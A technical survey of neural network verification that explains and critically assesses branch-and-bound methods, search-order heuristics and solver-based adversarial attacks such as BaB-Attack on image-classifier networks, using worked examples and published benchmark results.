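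Given three hours for each of 90 true properties of the ACAS Xu networks, CLEVEREST proved 62 and CEGAR-NN proved 41. CLEVEREST called the verifier once per property on average, the minimum for a proof, while CEGAR-NN called it 2.24 times. Part of the gap in proofs came from faults in the underlying verifier, which gave CEGAR-NN wrong answers about merged networks on 28 properties. When Zhao and colleagues added the attack-guided merging step to CEGAR-NN, these errors disappeared and it proved 55. The increase from 55 to 62 is a fairer measure of how much the attacks inside the loop helped.

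Almost all of the 900 robustness properties in a second set were violated. CLEVEREST settled 877 and was about 30 times faster on average than CEGAR-NN with attack-guided merging, which settled 860. The merging step first runs PGD on the original network and merges nothing if that attack succeeds. CLEVEREST then attacks the original network again and reports the violation. Much of the speed-up on these properties probably comes from this ordinary attack rather than from refinement.

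Verifiers still use this form of refinement. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) relies on CORA, a MATLAB toolbox that replaces a network with a smaller model and refines that model when a counterexample is spurious.

A successful attack can also help the verifier find the smallest change to an input that makes the network fail. In *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), Zhu, Wang and colleagues used PGD to find one failing input and measured its distance from the original. The smallest failing change cannot be larger than this distance, so their tool only needs limits on neuron values that hold within it. A smaller distance gives tighter limits, which leave fewer unstable neurons, each of which adds a yes-or-no variable to the exact optimisation problem. In their example, the attack finds a failure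 at distance 1, where only one of three hidden neurons can change state, compared with all three within distance 3. They reported speed-ups of up to 69 times over three other complete verifiers.

### Choosing the next split from the witness

DRG-BaB, the method of Li, Song and Li, keeps all the network's neurons and builds a simplified model by bounding each unstable ReLU with lines. Splitting on a neuron makes that model more precise. DRG stands for "directional relaxation gap", the error the method measures at each neuron when the real network runs on the witness.

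For every unstable neuron, let A be the coefficient with which its output enters the bound on the margin, and let z* be the input it receives at the witness. The score is

score = |A| × (upper line at z* − ReLU(z*)) if A < 0, and 0 otherwise.

DRG-BaB splits the neuron with the highest score, which measures how much that neuron's upper line lowers the bound at the witness. In a plain CROWN bound, the sum of |A| times the error over all neurons, including errors from lower lines, exactly equals the difference between the real margin and the bound at the witness.

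In the two-neuron example with c = 2.5, both coefficients are −1 and both upper lines are z/2 + 1. At the witness (1, −1), the first neuron receives 0. The upper line gives 1 and the real output is 0, so its score is 1. The second neuron receives 2, where the line and the real output agree, so its score is 0. The scores add up to 1, the distance from the bound of −0.5 to the real margin of 0.5. The verifier therefore splits the first neuron, and the rest of the proof follows the same neuron splits as before:

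| Subproblem | Lower bound | Witness | Error at first neuron | Error at second neuron | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | −0.5 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | split first neuron |
| First off | 0.5 | not needed | – | – | proved |
| First on | −0.5 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | split second neuron |
| First on, second on | 0.5 | not needed | – | – | proved |
| First on, second off | 0.5 | not needed | – | – | proved |

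A high score doesn't guarantee a better bound in both halves. In the half where the first neuron is on, the witness only moves to (1, 1), where the real margin is 0.5, so it is also spurious.

When a verifier splits on neurons, the sign rule still searches the whole input box, so it may return a witness outside the subproblem. That witness is worth testing anyway, because any input in the original box on which the network fails is a counterexample.

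The score leaves out lower lines because α-CROWN can adjust their slopes without splitting. If the constant in the one-neuron example were +0.1 instead of −0.1, the property would hold. CROWN's usual slope of 1 would give a bound of −0.9, but a slope of 0.5 would prove it. The upper line has no adjustable slope, although better slopes in earlier layers can lower it by narrowing the neuron's limits. If all the error at a witness came from lower lines, every score would be zero and the verifier would need another rule.

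Li, Song and Li illustrate the method with two neurons that have equal influence on the margin. The first receives inputs from −2 to 18 and the second from −4 to 4, so a rule based on width would split the first. At the witness, the first receives 8 and has an error of 1, while the second receives 0 and has an error of 2, so DRG-BaB splits the second.

The example is weaker evidence against BaBSR, the paper's main baseline. BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound. If even the best estimate is small, it uses a backup score, which multiplies a neuron's largest possible error by its influence. The largest errors in this example are 1.8 and 2, so the backup score would also select the second neuron.

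### What DRG-BaB's experiments measured

In March 2026, Li, Song and Li reported experiments with three ways of choosing which neurons to split inside α,β-CROWN: DRG-BaB, BaBSR and FSB. FSB shortlists neurons using scores that are quick to compute, then calculates the bounds each split would produce and selects the best split. They used three networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and one for handwritten digits. The table gives the mean number of branches and mean time per case.

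| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

On the Deep network, DRG-BaB needed about 200 times fewer branches than BaBSR but took only 28% less time. Most of these cases needed almost no search with either rule. The median was one branch for BaBSR and none for DRG-BaB, and a few hard cases account for most of BaBSR's mean branch count.

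A few hard cases had the opposite effect on the Wide network. DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR in 93% of cases and had a median of four branches to BaBSR's five, but its mean was 58% higher. It also left 4% of cases undecided at the time limit, compared with 3% for BaBSR. FSB had the lowest mean number of branches on all four networks, but its extra calculations made it the slowest of the three on Deep.

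Li, Song and Li also tested changes to parts of the score. Replacing the coefficient A with the real network's gradient at the witness had the largest effect, raising the mean number of branches from 8 to 310,939 on Deep and from 52,884 to 695,209 on Wide. A neuron that is off at the witness has a real gradient of zero, so its score becomes zero even if its upper line is the reason the proof failed. In the two-neuron example, the first neuron's input at (1, −1) is exactly zero, and most software gives it a slope of zero there. Its score then becomes zero, and because the second neuron's score was already zero, the rule cannot rank one above the other.

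The location of the witness mattered less. Measuring the errors at the centre of the box instead of at the witness raised the mean from 8 to 11 on Deep and from 52,884 to 79,847 on Wide. So on Deep, most of the advantage over BaBSR did not depend on using the witness.

Leaving the lower lines out of the score had a larger effect. Among cases solved both with and without them, the mean number of branches fell from 976 to 9 on Deep, from 1,334 to 227 on Wide and from 43,855 to 578 on Base. On Base, the number fell in 61 cases, stayed the same in 34 and rose in one. The paper's overall totals don't match the sums of its figures for the separate networks, so the separate figures are safer to use.

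All these measurements concern the effort needed to settle a case. DRG-BaB tests every witness on the real network and stops if the network fails on it, but the results don't separate proofs from violations. They also don't show how many counterexamples came from witnesses, or whether any witness exposed a violation that PGD had missed. According to Li, Song and Li, PGD or a verifier without splitting easily settles most of the digit benchmark, so that benchmark could provide little evidence on this anyway.

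## Choosing which subproblem to search first

Splitting leaves a verifier with a list of undecided subproblems. It has to choose which one to split next, and then bound the two halves. The simplest rule is first come, first served, which works through the tree of subproblems level by level. If the property is violated, a better choice can end the search much sooner, because the verifier can stop as soon as it finds one counterexample.

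If the property holds, the search order hardly matters. The verifier must prove every branch, and as long as it chooses which neuron to split based only on the current subproblem, every order produces the same tree.

Choosing a good order saves the most checks when only a few subproblems contain counterexamples. Suppose that n subproblems are waiting, each takes equally long to check, and m of them would yield a counterexample. Searching in random order takes (n + 1)/(m + 1) checks on average to find the first counterexample, including the successful check. With 999 subproblems, that is 500 checks if only one contains a counterexample and 10 if 99 do. A perfect order takes one check in both cases.

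### Eager falsification

A classifier with ten labels can fail in nine ways, one for each wrong label. *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking the wrong labels one at a time, starting with the one most likely to overtake the correct label.

Their method first computes a range for each label's score over the whole box. It uses symbolic intervals, which bound every neuron by two linear expressions in the inputs, much as CROWN does. If the correct label r has a score between l_r and u_r, and a wrong label s has a score between l_s and u_s, the label affinity is

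A(s, r) = u_s − l_r if u_s ≥ l_r, and −∞ otherwise.

If the affinity is −∞, s can never overtake r, so the method drops s without calling the verifier. Otherwise, the affinity is the negative of a lower bound on the margin between the two labels, so the method checks the label with the lowest bound first.

In an example from the paper, the correct label's score lies between 1 and 14, and the scores of three wrong labels lie in the ranges 4 to 24, −4 to 8, and −11 to 0. The wrong labels' affinities are 23, 7 and −∞. The verifier checks the first wrong label, then the second if necessary, and never checks the third.

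The order can change with the size of the perturbation. For one image of a handwritten 7, the network ranked 3 second and 9 third. At a moderate perturbation, 3 had the highest affinity, but at a larger one 9 did. At the smallest perturbation, every wrong label had an affinity of −∞, which proves robustness at that size.

Guo and colleagues added the method to four verifiers and reported speedups of up to 200 times in their abstract. The largest speedup, 218 times, came from a network that was robust on all 100 test images. The intervals alone ruled out every wrong label, and the total time fell from 2,362 seconds to about 11. The order of the labels contributed nothing to this result because there were no counterexamples to find. Even if one of the nine wrong labels had a counterexample, ordering them could hardly save so much, because a random order would check only five labels on average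 and nine at worst, assuming all labels take equally long.

Neurify is a fairer test of the ordering because it already discarded impossible labels. At best, the verifier became 5.55 times as fast, which the paper reports as 4.55 because it divides the time saved by the new running time. Guo and colleagues attribute the speedup entirely to sorting. However, the gains were larger at small perturbations, where fewer images have counterexamples, so something else may have contributed.

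In most settings, labels ranked nearer the top had counterexamples more often. In one exception, the fourth label had them more often than the first because the intervals overestimated the range of some scores. Ranking the labels helped little when perturbations were large, because many wrong labels then have counterexamples and most search orders find one quickly.

### Counterexample potentiality

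Two methods from 2025 rank the subproblems inside branch and bound. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, presented a verifier called ABONN. Two months later, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, presented Oliva. Both use a score called counterexample potentiality. A subproblem scores −∞ once it is proved and +∞ if its relaxation witness is a real counterexample. If its lower bound L is negative and the witness is spurious, the score is

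λ · d/K + (1 − λ) · L/L_min.

Here d is the number of neurons the verifier has split to reach the subproblem, and K is the number of ReLU neurons in the network. L_min is the lowest bound in the tree, which keeps the second fraction between 0 and 1. The weight λ is 0.5 in both tools.

The first term grows with the number of splits. Splitting tightens the relaxation, so a bound that is still negative deep in the tree is more likely to reflect a real failure. The second term grows as the bound falls further below zero, since the real margin may then be lower too. Neither term is conclusive, because a loose relaxation can also make the bound negative.

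On large networks, the depth term has little effect. One of the test networks has 6,244 ReLU neurons, so twenty splits add only 0.0016 to the score, while the bound can add up to 0.5. The search then takes subproblems in nearly "lowest bound first" order, the rule that eager falsification applies to labels.

### Three ways to use the score

Both tools start at the top of the tree and choose a branch at each fork until they reach a subproblem they have not yet opened. Each branch has a value R, the highest score among its unopened subproblems.

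The greedy version of Oliva always takes the branch with the higher R. This leads to the highest-scoring subproblem in the whole tree.

ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. At each fork it takes the branch with the higher value of

R + c · √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the number of subproblems in the tree below and including the fork, and n is the number in the branch. The second term is large for branches that the search has rarely visited. The constant c sets how much this counts, and its default is 0.2.

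The other version of Oliva uses simulated annealing, a method named after the slow cooling of metal. It has a temperature T, which starts at 1 and falls by 1% before each trip down the tree. At a fork whose branches have values R_high and R_low, Oliva computes

p = exp(−(R_high − R_low)/T).

With probability p, the search picks one of the two branches by a fair coin flip. Otherwise, it takes the branch with the higher value. It therefore takes the lower-valued branch with probability p/2, which shrinks as the temperature falls.

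### A small tree

This example uses a network with ten ReLU neurons and the invented bounds below. The verifier has split three subproblems so far, and every candidate counterexample has been spurious.

| Subproblem | Splits | Lower bound | Score | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 0 | −4.0 | – | split into A and B |
| A | 1 | −3.4 | – | split into C and D |
| B | 1 | −2.4 | 0.350 | waiting |
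| C | 2 | −3.0 | – | split into E and F |
| D | 2 | −2.8 | 0.450 | waiting |
| E | 3 | −2.6 | 0.475 | waiting |
| F | 3 | 0.3 | −∞ | proved |

The score of E, for example, is 0.5 × 3/10 + 0.5 × 2.6/4 = 0.475.

A first-come, first-served rule opens B, which has waited longest. Eager falsification does not rank neuron splits, but its lowest-bound-first rule would select D. Greedy Oliva opens E, which has the highest score because it is the deepest.

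ABONN compares A and B at the top fork. The tree contains seven subproblems, five in A's branch and one in B's. A's value is 0.475 + 0.176 = 0.651 and B's is 0.350 + 0.395 = 0.745, so ABONN opens B despite its lower score.

Simulated annealing chooses at random. On its fourth trip the temperature is 0.96, and the probabilities are 44% for B, 29% for E and 27% for D. If the same scores came up after 300 trips, when the temperature is 0.05, the probabilities would be 67% for E, 29% for D and 4% for B.

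If splitting E exposes a counterexample, greedy Oliva finishes after two more bounds, while ABONN first spends time on B. If the only counterexample is in B, ABONN has the advantage. If the property holds, both methods must prove B, D and E.

### Violated and proved cases

Fukuda and colleagues compared ABONN with a level-by-level search that used the same bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons. Each of the 552 problems had a limit of 1,000 seconds. On three networks for CIFAR-10 photographs, ABONN settled 248 of 336 problems and the level-by-level search settled 76. On two networks for handwritten digits, ABONN settled 149 of 216, slightly fewer than the 154 settled by the level-by-level search. The maximum speedups in the abstract are 15.2 times on digits and 24.7 times on CIFAR-10, but the results section reports 20 to 80 times on CIFAR-10.

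On one of the digit networks, ABONN was faster on violated properties and about equally fast on proved ones, as expected. On the CIFAR-10 Deep network, however, it was faster on proved properties too. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that the new order led to better choices of neuron, which is possible only if the choice depends on more than the subproblem itself. Otherwise, both searches build the same tree, and some other difference between the programs must explain the speedup on proved properties.

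Zhang and colleagues tested Oliva on 690 problems against a similar level-by-level baseline. They highlight speedups of 25 times on digits and 80 times on CIFAR-10, but typical speedups were much smaller. The table shows the greedy version's speedup over the baseline.

| Network | Median | Mean | Largest | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two layers | 1.04 | 2.49 | 22.02 | 0.11 |
| Digits, four layers | 1.10 | 1.38 | 5.84 | 0.02 |
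| CIFAR-10 Base | 6.93 | 13.73 | 80.97 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 2.80 | 5.37 | 54.23 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 2.95 | 7.48 | 68.44 | 0.81 |
| All | 2.21 | 7.27 | 80.97 | 0.02 |

In the worst case, greedy Oliva took 50 times as long as the baseline. The largest speedups came from problems on which the baseline ran for about 1,000 seconds, so they partly reflect the time limit.

Oliva's median speedup on violated properties was about 2.5 on Base and 3 on Deep, but on proved properties it was about as fast as the baseline. Base's overall median speedup was much higher, at 6.93, probably because the breakdown by verdict covers only problems that both tools settled. Greedy Oliva settled 154 of the 173 Base problems and the baseline settled 42, so the overall median must include many problems on which the baseline ran out of time.

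The greedy and annealing versions had almost the same overall median, 2.21 and 2.18. This is surprising because the annealing version chooses almost at random in a small tree. Each trip adds two subproblems, so a tree reaches 100 subproblems after about 50 trips. The temperature is still 0.6 then, and a branch whose value is 0.125 lower than its neighbour's has a 41% chance of being chosen. More than half the trees in the experiments had between 50 and 1,000 subproblems. The score may therefore account for less of the speedup than the comparison with the baseline suggests.

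Because the annealing version searches randomly, running it again can find a counterexample that an earlier run missed. On 34 violated problems, repeated runs found several counterexamples that ABONN did not. The extra time used by repeated runs might explain this, but in one case Zhang and colleagues let ABONN continue past the time limit and it still failed.

Two features of these experiments probably make ordering look more useful than it would be in a full pipeline. First, Zhang and colleagues selected problems that needed at least one split, but did not exclude those that PGD could solve. When an attack runs first, only the violations it misses reach branch and bound. Second, Oliva and ABONN open one subproblem at a time on an ordinary processor. α,β-CROWN works in large batches, so in a tree of a few hundred subproblems it could open all the waiting ones at once.

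### Skipping subproblems that cannot yet be proved

Ordering does little for true properties, so a verifier needs another way to save time on them. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of subproblems the verifier has to bound. Along any path down the tree, the lower bound usually rises with each split until it becomes positive, at a point they call the verdict boundary. Ordinary branch and bound computes a bound at every step up to this point, although only the last one settles the subproblem.

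The tool BMiner splits several neurons at once and skips the steps in between. One version tests subproblems 1, 2, 4 and then 8 splits ahead until it finds a positive bound, then uses binary search to find where the bound first becomes positive. The other version extrapolates from bounds it has already computed. If the bound is −4 at the top and −2.5 after three splits, it has risen by 0.5 per split and should reach zero after eight, so BMiner tests the subproblem eight splits down. If that bound is positive, BMiner checks whether fewer splits would have been enough.

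A proof made after eight splits covers only the inputs that match all eight on-or-off choices. BMiner therefore adds eight side branches to its list, one for the opposite choice at each split. These branches cover the rest of the box, so skipping steps does not make the proof unsound.

BMiner works best when bounds rise steadily. In α,β-CROWN, they can fall after a split because the verifier readjusts the slopes of its lower lines each time. Ren and colleagues found that the bound never fell along 97% to 99% of paths on four networks, but only 72% on the fifth. When a bound falls, BMiner can still return correct proofs, though it may do some unnecessary work.

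The extrapolating version reduced the average time by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. Its largest reduction on a single problem was 44.7%, and in the worst case it took 16.7% longer. The version that looks 1, 2, 4 and 8 splits ahead reduced the time by about 4% on average. Most of the time saved came from long paths, which have more steps to skip.

The same experiments compared Oliva with α,β-CROWN on 500 problems:

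| Tool | Violated | Proved | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 44 | 284 | 328 |
| α,β-CROWN | 7 | 364 | 371 |
| BMiner, extrapolating | 12 | 373 | 385 |

Oliva found six times as many violations as α,β-CROWN but settled fewer problems overall. The two tools also compute bounds differently, so these totals do not isolate the effect of search order. The paper does not specify whether α,β-CROWN ran its usual PGD attack first. If it did, Oliva found violations that PGD had missed. If not, PGD might have found many of the 44 violations in seconds.

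BMiner changes how the verifier moves along a path, and Ren and colleagues leave the order of the paths to future work. A verifier could use both a score to choose the next path and extrapolation to decide how far down to test it.

### ACT in the 2026 competition

ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, draws on all four methods. Its two developers also co-wrote the papers on ABONN, Oliva and BMiner. Ladner and colleagues report that ACT came tenth of 13 tools in the 2026 competition, scoring 650.3 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0.

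Part of the gap arises because ACT entered 12 benchmarks, each worth up to 100 points, while α,β-CROWN entered 24. But Bright, a tool from the University of Kent, scored 1,000.5 points on only 11 benchmarks, an average of 91 per benchmark compared with ACT's 54. ACT also lost points for ten incorrect answers.

The ranking therefore shows that these search methods did not make ACT competitive overall. It is weak evidence about whether they helped, because the score also depends on ACT's bounds, software and wrong answers. Faster answers earn no extra points, so a better search order raises the score only if ACT solves a case that would otherwise time out. Some of ACT's 759 counterexamples may also have come from fuzzing, which tests many mutated inputs, rather than from branch and bound.

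The competition may also contain few cases where the search order could matter. SuperSimple, which has no branch and bound, found 1,007 violations, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, so most of the violations that tools found evidently needed no tree search.

A direct test would use violated properties for which PGD had failed to find a counterexample. It would run one verifier with the same bounds and the same choice of neurons, change only the order in which it searches subproblems, and count how many subproblems the verifier opened before it found a counterexample.

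## Searching over activation patterns instead of inputs

PGD misses some violations even after hundreds of restarts, and more restarts may not find them either. An attack can instead search over activation patterns, that is, over which ReLU neurons are on and off. The box contains infinitely many inputs, but they produce only finitely many patterns, and once an attack fixes a pattern, it can find the worst input for that pattern exactly.

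### What fixing a pattern achieves

With every neuron fixed, the network is linear, so a single linear program finds the lowest margin among all inputs with that pattern. In the two-neuron example with c = 1.5, the four patterns divide the box into four triangles that meet at its centre:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Triangle | Margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right | 1.5 − 2x₁ | −0.5, where x₁ = 1 |
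| on | off | top | 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ | −0.5, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | bottom | 1.5 − x₁ + x₂ | −0.5, at (1, −1) |
| off | off | left | 1.5 | 1.5, everywhere |

PGD gets stuck in the left triangle because the gradient there is zero. A search over activation patterns doesn't need a gradient to leave that triangle. It solves one linear program for the triangle, gets 1.5, and tries another pattern. Any of the other three patterns gives a counterexample.

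The difficulty is now in choosing the pattern, since n unstable neurons can have up to 2ⁿ of them.

### The mixed-integer formulation

A general-purpose solver can look for the pattern and the input together. The problem it solves is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron, with input z between l and u and output a, gets one binary variable s:

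a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·s, a ≤ z − l(1 − s), s ∈ {0, 1}.

If s = 0, the condition a ≤ u·s forces the output to 0, and a ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0, so the neuron is off. If s = 1, the last inequality becomes a ≤ z, which together with a ≥ z gives a = z, so the neuron is on. Neurons that are always on or always off throughout the box need no binary variable.

The solver minimises the margin subject to these conditions and to the constraints set by the network's linear layers and the limits of the box. Given enough time, it returns m* and an input that attains it, so it works as both a complete verifier and the strongest possible attack.

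If s may take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions describe the same triangle as the linear relaxation of a ReLU. Solvers use this relaxation to compute bounds, then branch by setting one s to 0 or 1. Loose limits l and u weaken these bounds. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) point out in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that the coefficients built from these limits grow exponentially with the number of layers.

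*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why general solvers are slow at this task: they don't exploit the problem's origin in a neural network, they can't use the near-misses that a fast attack produces, and they mostly run on CPUs. The paper's method, BaB-Attack, addresses all three. It still calls a general solver, Gurobi, but only on problems in which it has already fixed the states of many neurons.

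### The pool of near-misses

BaB-Attack begins with a version of PGD whose starting points are chosen to produce varied network outputs. This attack usually fails on the cases BaB-Attack is meant for, but it finds many inputs with small positive margins. BaB-Attack keeps the best of them in a pool, runs each through the network and records its activation pattern. No two inputs in the pool may have the same pattern.

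Later steps add to the pool. While bounding a subproblem, α,β-CROWN runs PGD from an input recovered from the bounding calculation, and BaB-Attack collects the results. BaB-Attack also adds Gurobi's solutions. When the pool is full, inputs with lower margins replace those with higher ones.

Two searches then run in parallel. One runs on the GPU, starting from the whole box and fixing more and more neurons. The other runs on CPU cores and searches around complete patterns from the pool.

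### The top-down search

Verifiers usually explore the subproblem with the lowest bound first, which produces a wide, shallow tree. An attack needs only one complete activation pattern with a counterexample, so BaB-Attack uses beam search to go deep quickly, keeping only a limited number of subproblems at each level.

In each round, BaB-Attack splits every subproblem it has kept on eight neurons at once, producing 2⁸ = 256 smaller ones. α,β-CROWN bounds them all in one batch. BaB-Attack then draws at random the subproblems to keep for the next round. One with lower bound L has a weight of

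exp(−0.1 × L) if L < 0, and 0 otherwise.

If a GPU can bound 4,096 subproblems at a time, BaB-Attack keeps 16 in each round.

The preference for low bounds is mild. If three subproblems have bounds of −2, −1 and 0.5, their probabilities of being drawn first are 52%, 48% and 0%. For two subproblems with bounds of −20 and −10, the probabilities would be 73% and 27%.

BaB-Attack passes some of the kept subproblems to Gurobi before the beam search has fixed every neuron. Gurobi then solves the mixed-integer program with the neurons chosen so far held fixed. In the experiments, the time limit for each of these smaller programs was between 30 seconds and six minutes, depending on the network.

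### Diving

After a few rounds, the beam search has fixed only a few dozen neurons out of thousands, and the remaining program may still be too large. Diving fixes many more at once without exploring the alternatives. General solvers also dive, but BaB-Attack uses the pool to decide which neurons to fix.

For each neuron, BaB-Attack computes the share of pool inputs that agree on its state. If the share reaches a threshold, the dive fixes the neuron in that state. Suppose a network has five unstable neurons and the pool holds three inputs, with patterns 11010, 10010 and 11011, where 1 means on. All three inputs agree on the first, third and fourth neurons. A dive that requires full agreement fixes those neurons and leaves four patterns to search instead of 32. If the beam search has also turned the second neuron on, only two patterns remain.

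The method assumes that a real counterexample shares the features common to the near-misses. A lower agreement threshold fixes more neurons and makes the program easier to solve, but is more likely to exclude every counterexample. The experiments set the threshold at full agreement.

### Large neighbourhood search

The bottom-up search takes one near-miss from the pool, fixes most neurons in their states for that input and frees the rest. Gurobi then looks for the lowest margin over all settings of the free neurons. This is a large neighbourhood search, a standard technique in integer programming. Zhang and colleagues found that running PGD again from the near-misses didn't help, because PGD or a stronger attack had already optimised them.

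Changing the neighbourhood helps in the two-neuron example, where PGD gets stuck at (−0.5, 0.2) with both neurons off. If the search keeps the second neuron off but lets the first be on or off, it covers both the left and top triangles, and the solver returns (1, 1), where the margin is −0.5.

BaB-Attack frees the neurons whose activation varies most across the inputs in the pool. The paper sets the threshold for this variation to zero, which would free every neuron if applied literally. Presumably the intended rule is to free a neuron if even one input differs from the others. In the five-neuron example, the search would then free the second and fifth neurons whichever of the three inputs it started from, and a dive would cover part of the same neighbourhood. The neighbourhood grows when an input with a new pattern enters the pool, which is one reason to add Gurobi's solutions to the pool.

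### Where the bounds prune and where they only rank

A positive lower bound proves that a subproblem contains no counterexample, so BaB-Attack can safely discard it. If the bound is negative, it only affects how likely the beam search is to keep the subproblem. The search drops most subproblems with negative bounds, even though any of them might contain a counterexample.

Diving and neighbourhood search use the pool, not α,β-CROWN's bounds, to choose which neurons to fix, and the patterns they exclude may include every counterexample. Gurobi prunes with its own bounds inside each smaller program, but a proof that the program has no counterexample covers only the patterns still allowed there.

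As with other attacks, BaB-Attack's failure to find an adversarial example therefore does not prove that none exists. Zhang and colleagues note that a beam search that returned to the subproblems it had dropped would eventually settle every case, but would often need an infeasible amount of time and memory.

### How the 2022 experiments chose their cases

Zhang and colleagues started from all 10,000 test images for each of eight networks, two for handwritten digits and six for CIFAR-10 photographs. They ran two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps from 500 starting points, and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to prove the networks robust on the images that survived. The "hard instances" were the images with neither a counterexample nor a proof.

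Two of the CIFAR-10 networks were trained in a way designed to make proofs easier, and they left one hard instance between them, compared with 3,200 for the other six networks. They are small convolutional networks with just over 1,000 to about 6,000 ReLU neurons. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the perturbation size ε was 0.3 for digits and 2/255 for photographs.

The table shows how many counterexamples each method found among the hard instances, and the mean time for the solver-based attacks. Gurobi alone and BaB-Attack each had an hour per image and eight CPU cores, and BaB-Attack also used a GPU. Square, which makes random changes to square patches of the image, was the most successful of six other attacks on the input.

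| Network | Hard instances | Square | Gurobi alone | BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits A | 47 | 4 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) |
| Digits B | 616 | 3 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) |
| CIFAR-10 C | 151 | 0 | 3 (989 s) | 3 (55 s) |
| CIFAR-10 D | 265 | 0 | 1 (867 s) | 1 (96 s) |
| CIFAR-10 E | 914 | 0 | 3 (1,852 s) | 6 (108 s) |
| CIFAR-10 F | 1,207 | 0 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) |

BaB-Attack found 88 counterexamples in total, while Gurobi found 56 and Square found 7. Gurobi was a strong baseline because it received the tight neuron bounds that α-CROWN computes.

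### How to read the success rates

BaB-Attack succeeded on 43% of the hard instances for network A but on less than 1% for networks D and E. These percentages are shares of all hard instances, many of which may have no counterexample. Nobody knows how many, because neither an attack nor a verifier could settle them.

The selection also makes attacks on the input look weaker than they are. PGD and AutoAttack score zero because every image they could solve was removed. Square is part of AutoAttack, so it had already failed on every remaining image, though with a smaller budget. On the same six networks, the faster attacks had found counterexamples for 13,430 images before BaB-Attack started, and BaB-Attack added 88, an increase of 0.7%. The experiments show that a search over activation patterns can find violations that a PGD attack with a large budget misses, but they don't show how well it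 would do on the ones PGD finds.

The time budgets weren't equal either. Square averaged at most about 12 seconds, while BaB-Attack could run for an hour. But the PGD attacks used to select the images had already taken hundreds of thousands of steps per image, so a few more minutes of PGD probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

The comparison with Gurobi is fairer, because the selection did not remove the cases that Gurobi could solve. BaB-Attack found at least as many counterexamples as Gurobi on every network and was 9 to 18 times faster on all but A. But the mean times behind these ratios leave out cases that ran out of time, and each method's mean covers a different set of images. On D, each mean comes from a single image.

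Leaving out the failures also hides most of the computing time. On E, BaB-Attack found six counterexamples and failed on 908 images. If each failure used the full hour, the search took about 150 hours of computing per counterexample, although some runs may have stopped earlier. On A, the same calculation gives less than an hour and a half.

BaB-Attack slightly narrows the range in which a network's robust accuracy can lie. On network B, α,β-CROWN had proved 67.46% of the test images robust, and attacks that use little compute had failed on 73.62%. The 32 new counterexamples lower the upper figure to 73.30%. Where BaB-Attack failed, it still usually found inputs with lower margins than PGD or AutoAttack had on the four networks where Zhang and colleagues compared them. Those inputs lower the upper bound on m* but don't settle whether the image is robust.

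### Which parts of BaB-Attack did the work

Zhang and colleagues also ran BaB-Attack with some of its parts switched off. The table shows how many counterexamples each version found on the two digit-recognition networks.

| Version | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Random beam search | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by bounds | 16 | 6 |
| Guided, with diving | 16 | 10 |
| Guided, with neighbourhood search | 20 | 31 |
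| Guided, with both | 20 | 32 |

On network A, using the bounds doubled the number of successes. The preference for low bounds is mild, so much of that improvement may have come from discarding subproblems with positive bounds rather than from ranking the others.

On network B, the harder of the two, most of the gain came from the neighbourhood search, a local search that started from the failed attempts of a low-compute attack. It raised the number of counterexamples from 6 to 31. Diving added four counterexamples without this search but only one with it, for a total of 32. Every version that included the neighbourhood search also used the guided beam search, so the results don't show how much the verifier's bounds contributed to that total.

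### α,β-CROWN today, and larger networks

Zhang and colleagues built BaB-Attack into α,β-CROWN in 2022. The description of α,β-CROWN in the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues lists the mixed-integer formulation among the core techniques, but not BaB-Attack. The tool uses that formulation on smaller networks, with limits from α-CROWN. The other additions since β-CROWN mostly help with proofs. For instance, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS add cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation without excluding any possible counterexample.

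*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes Clip-and-Verify, a newer component that could help both proofs and attacks. It cuts away parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the neuron limits in what remains. It works whether the verifier splits on neurons or splits the input box. Tighter limits would let a search like BaB-Attack discard more subproblems, and today's α,β-CROWN would probably prove some of the 3,200 cases it left open in 2022.

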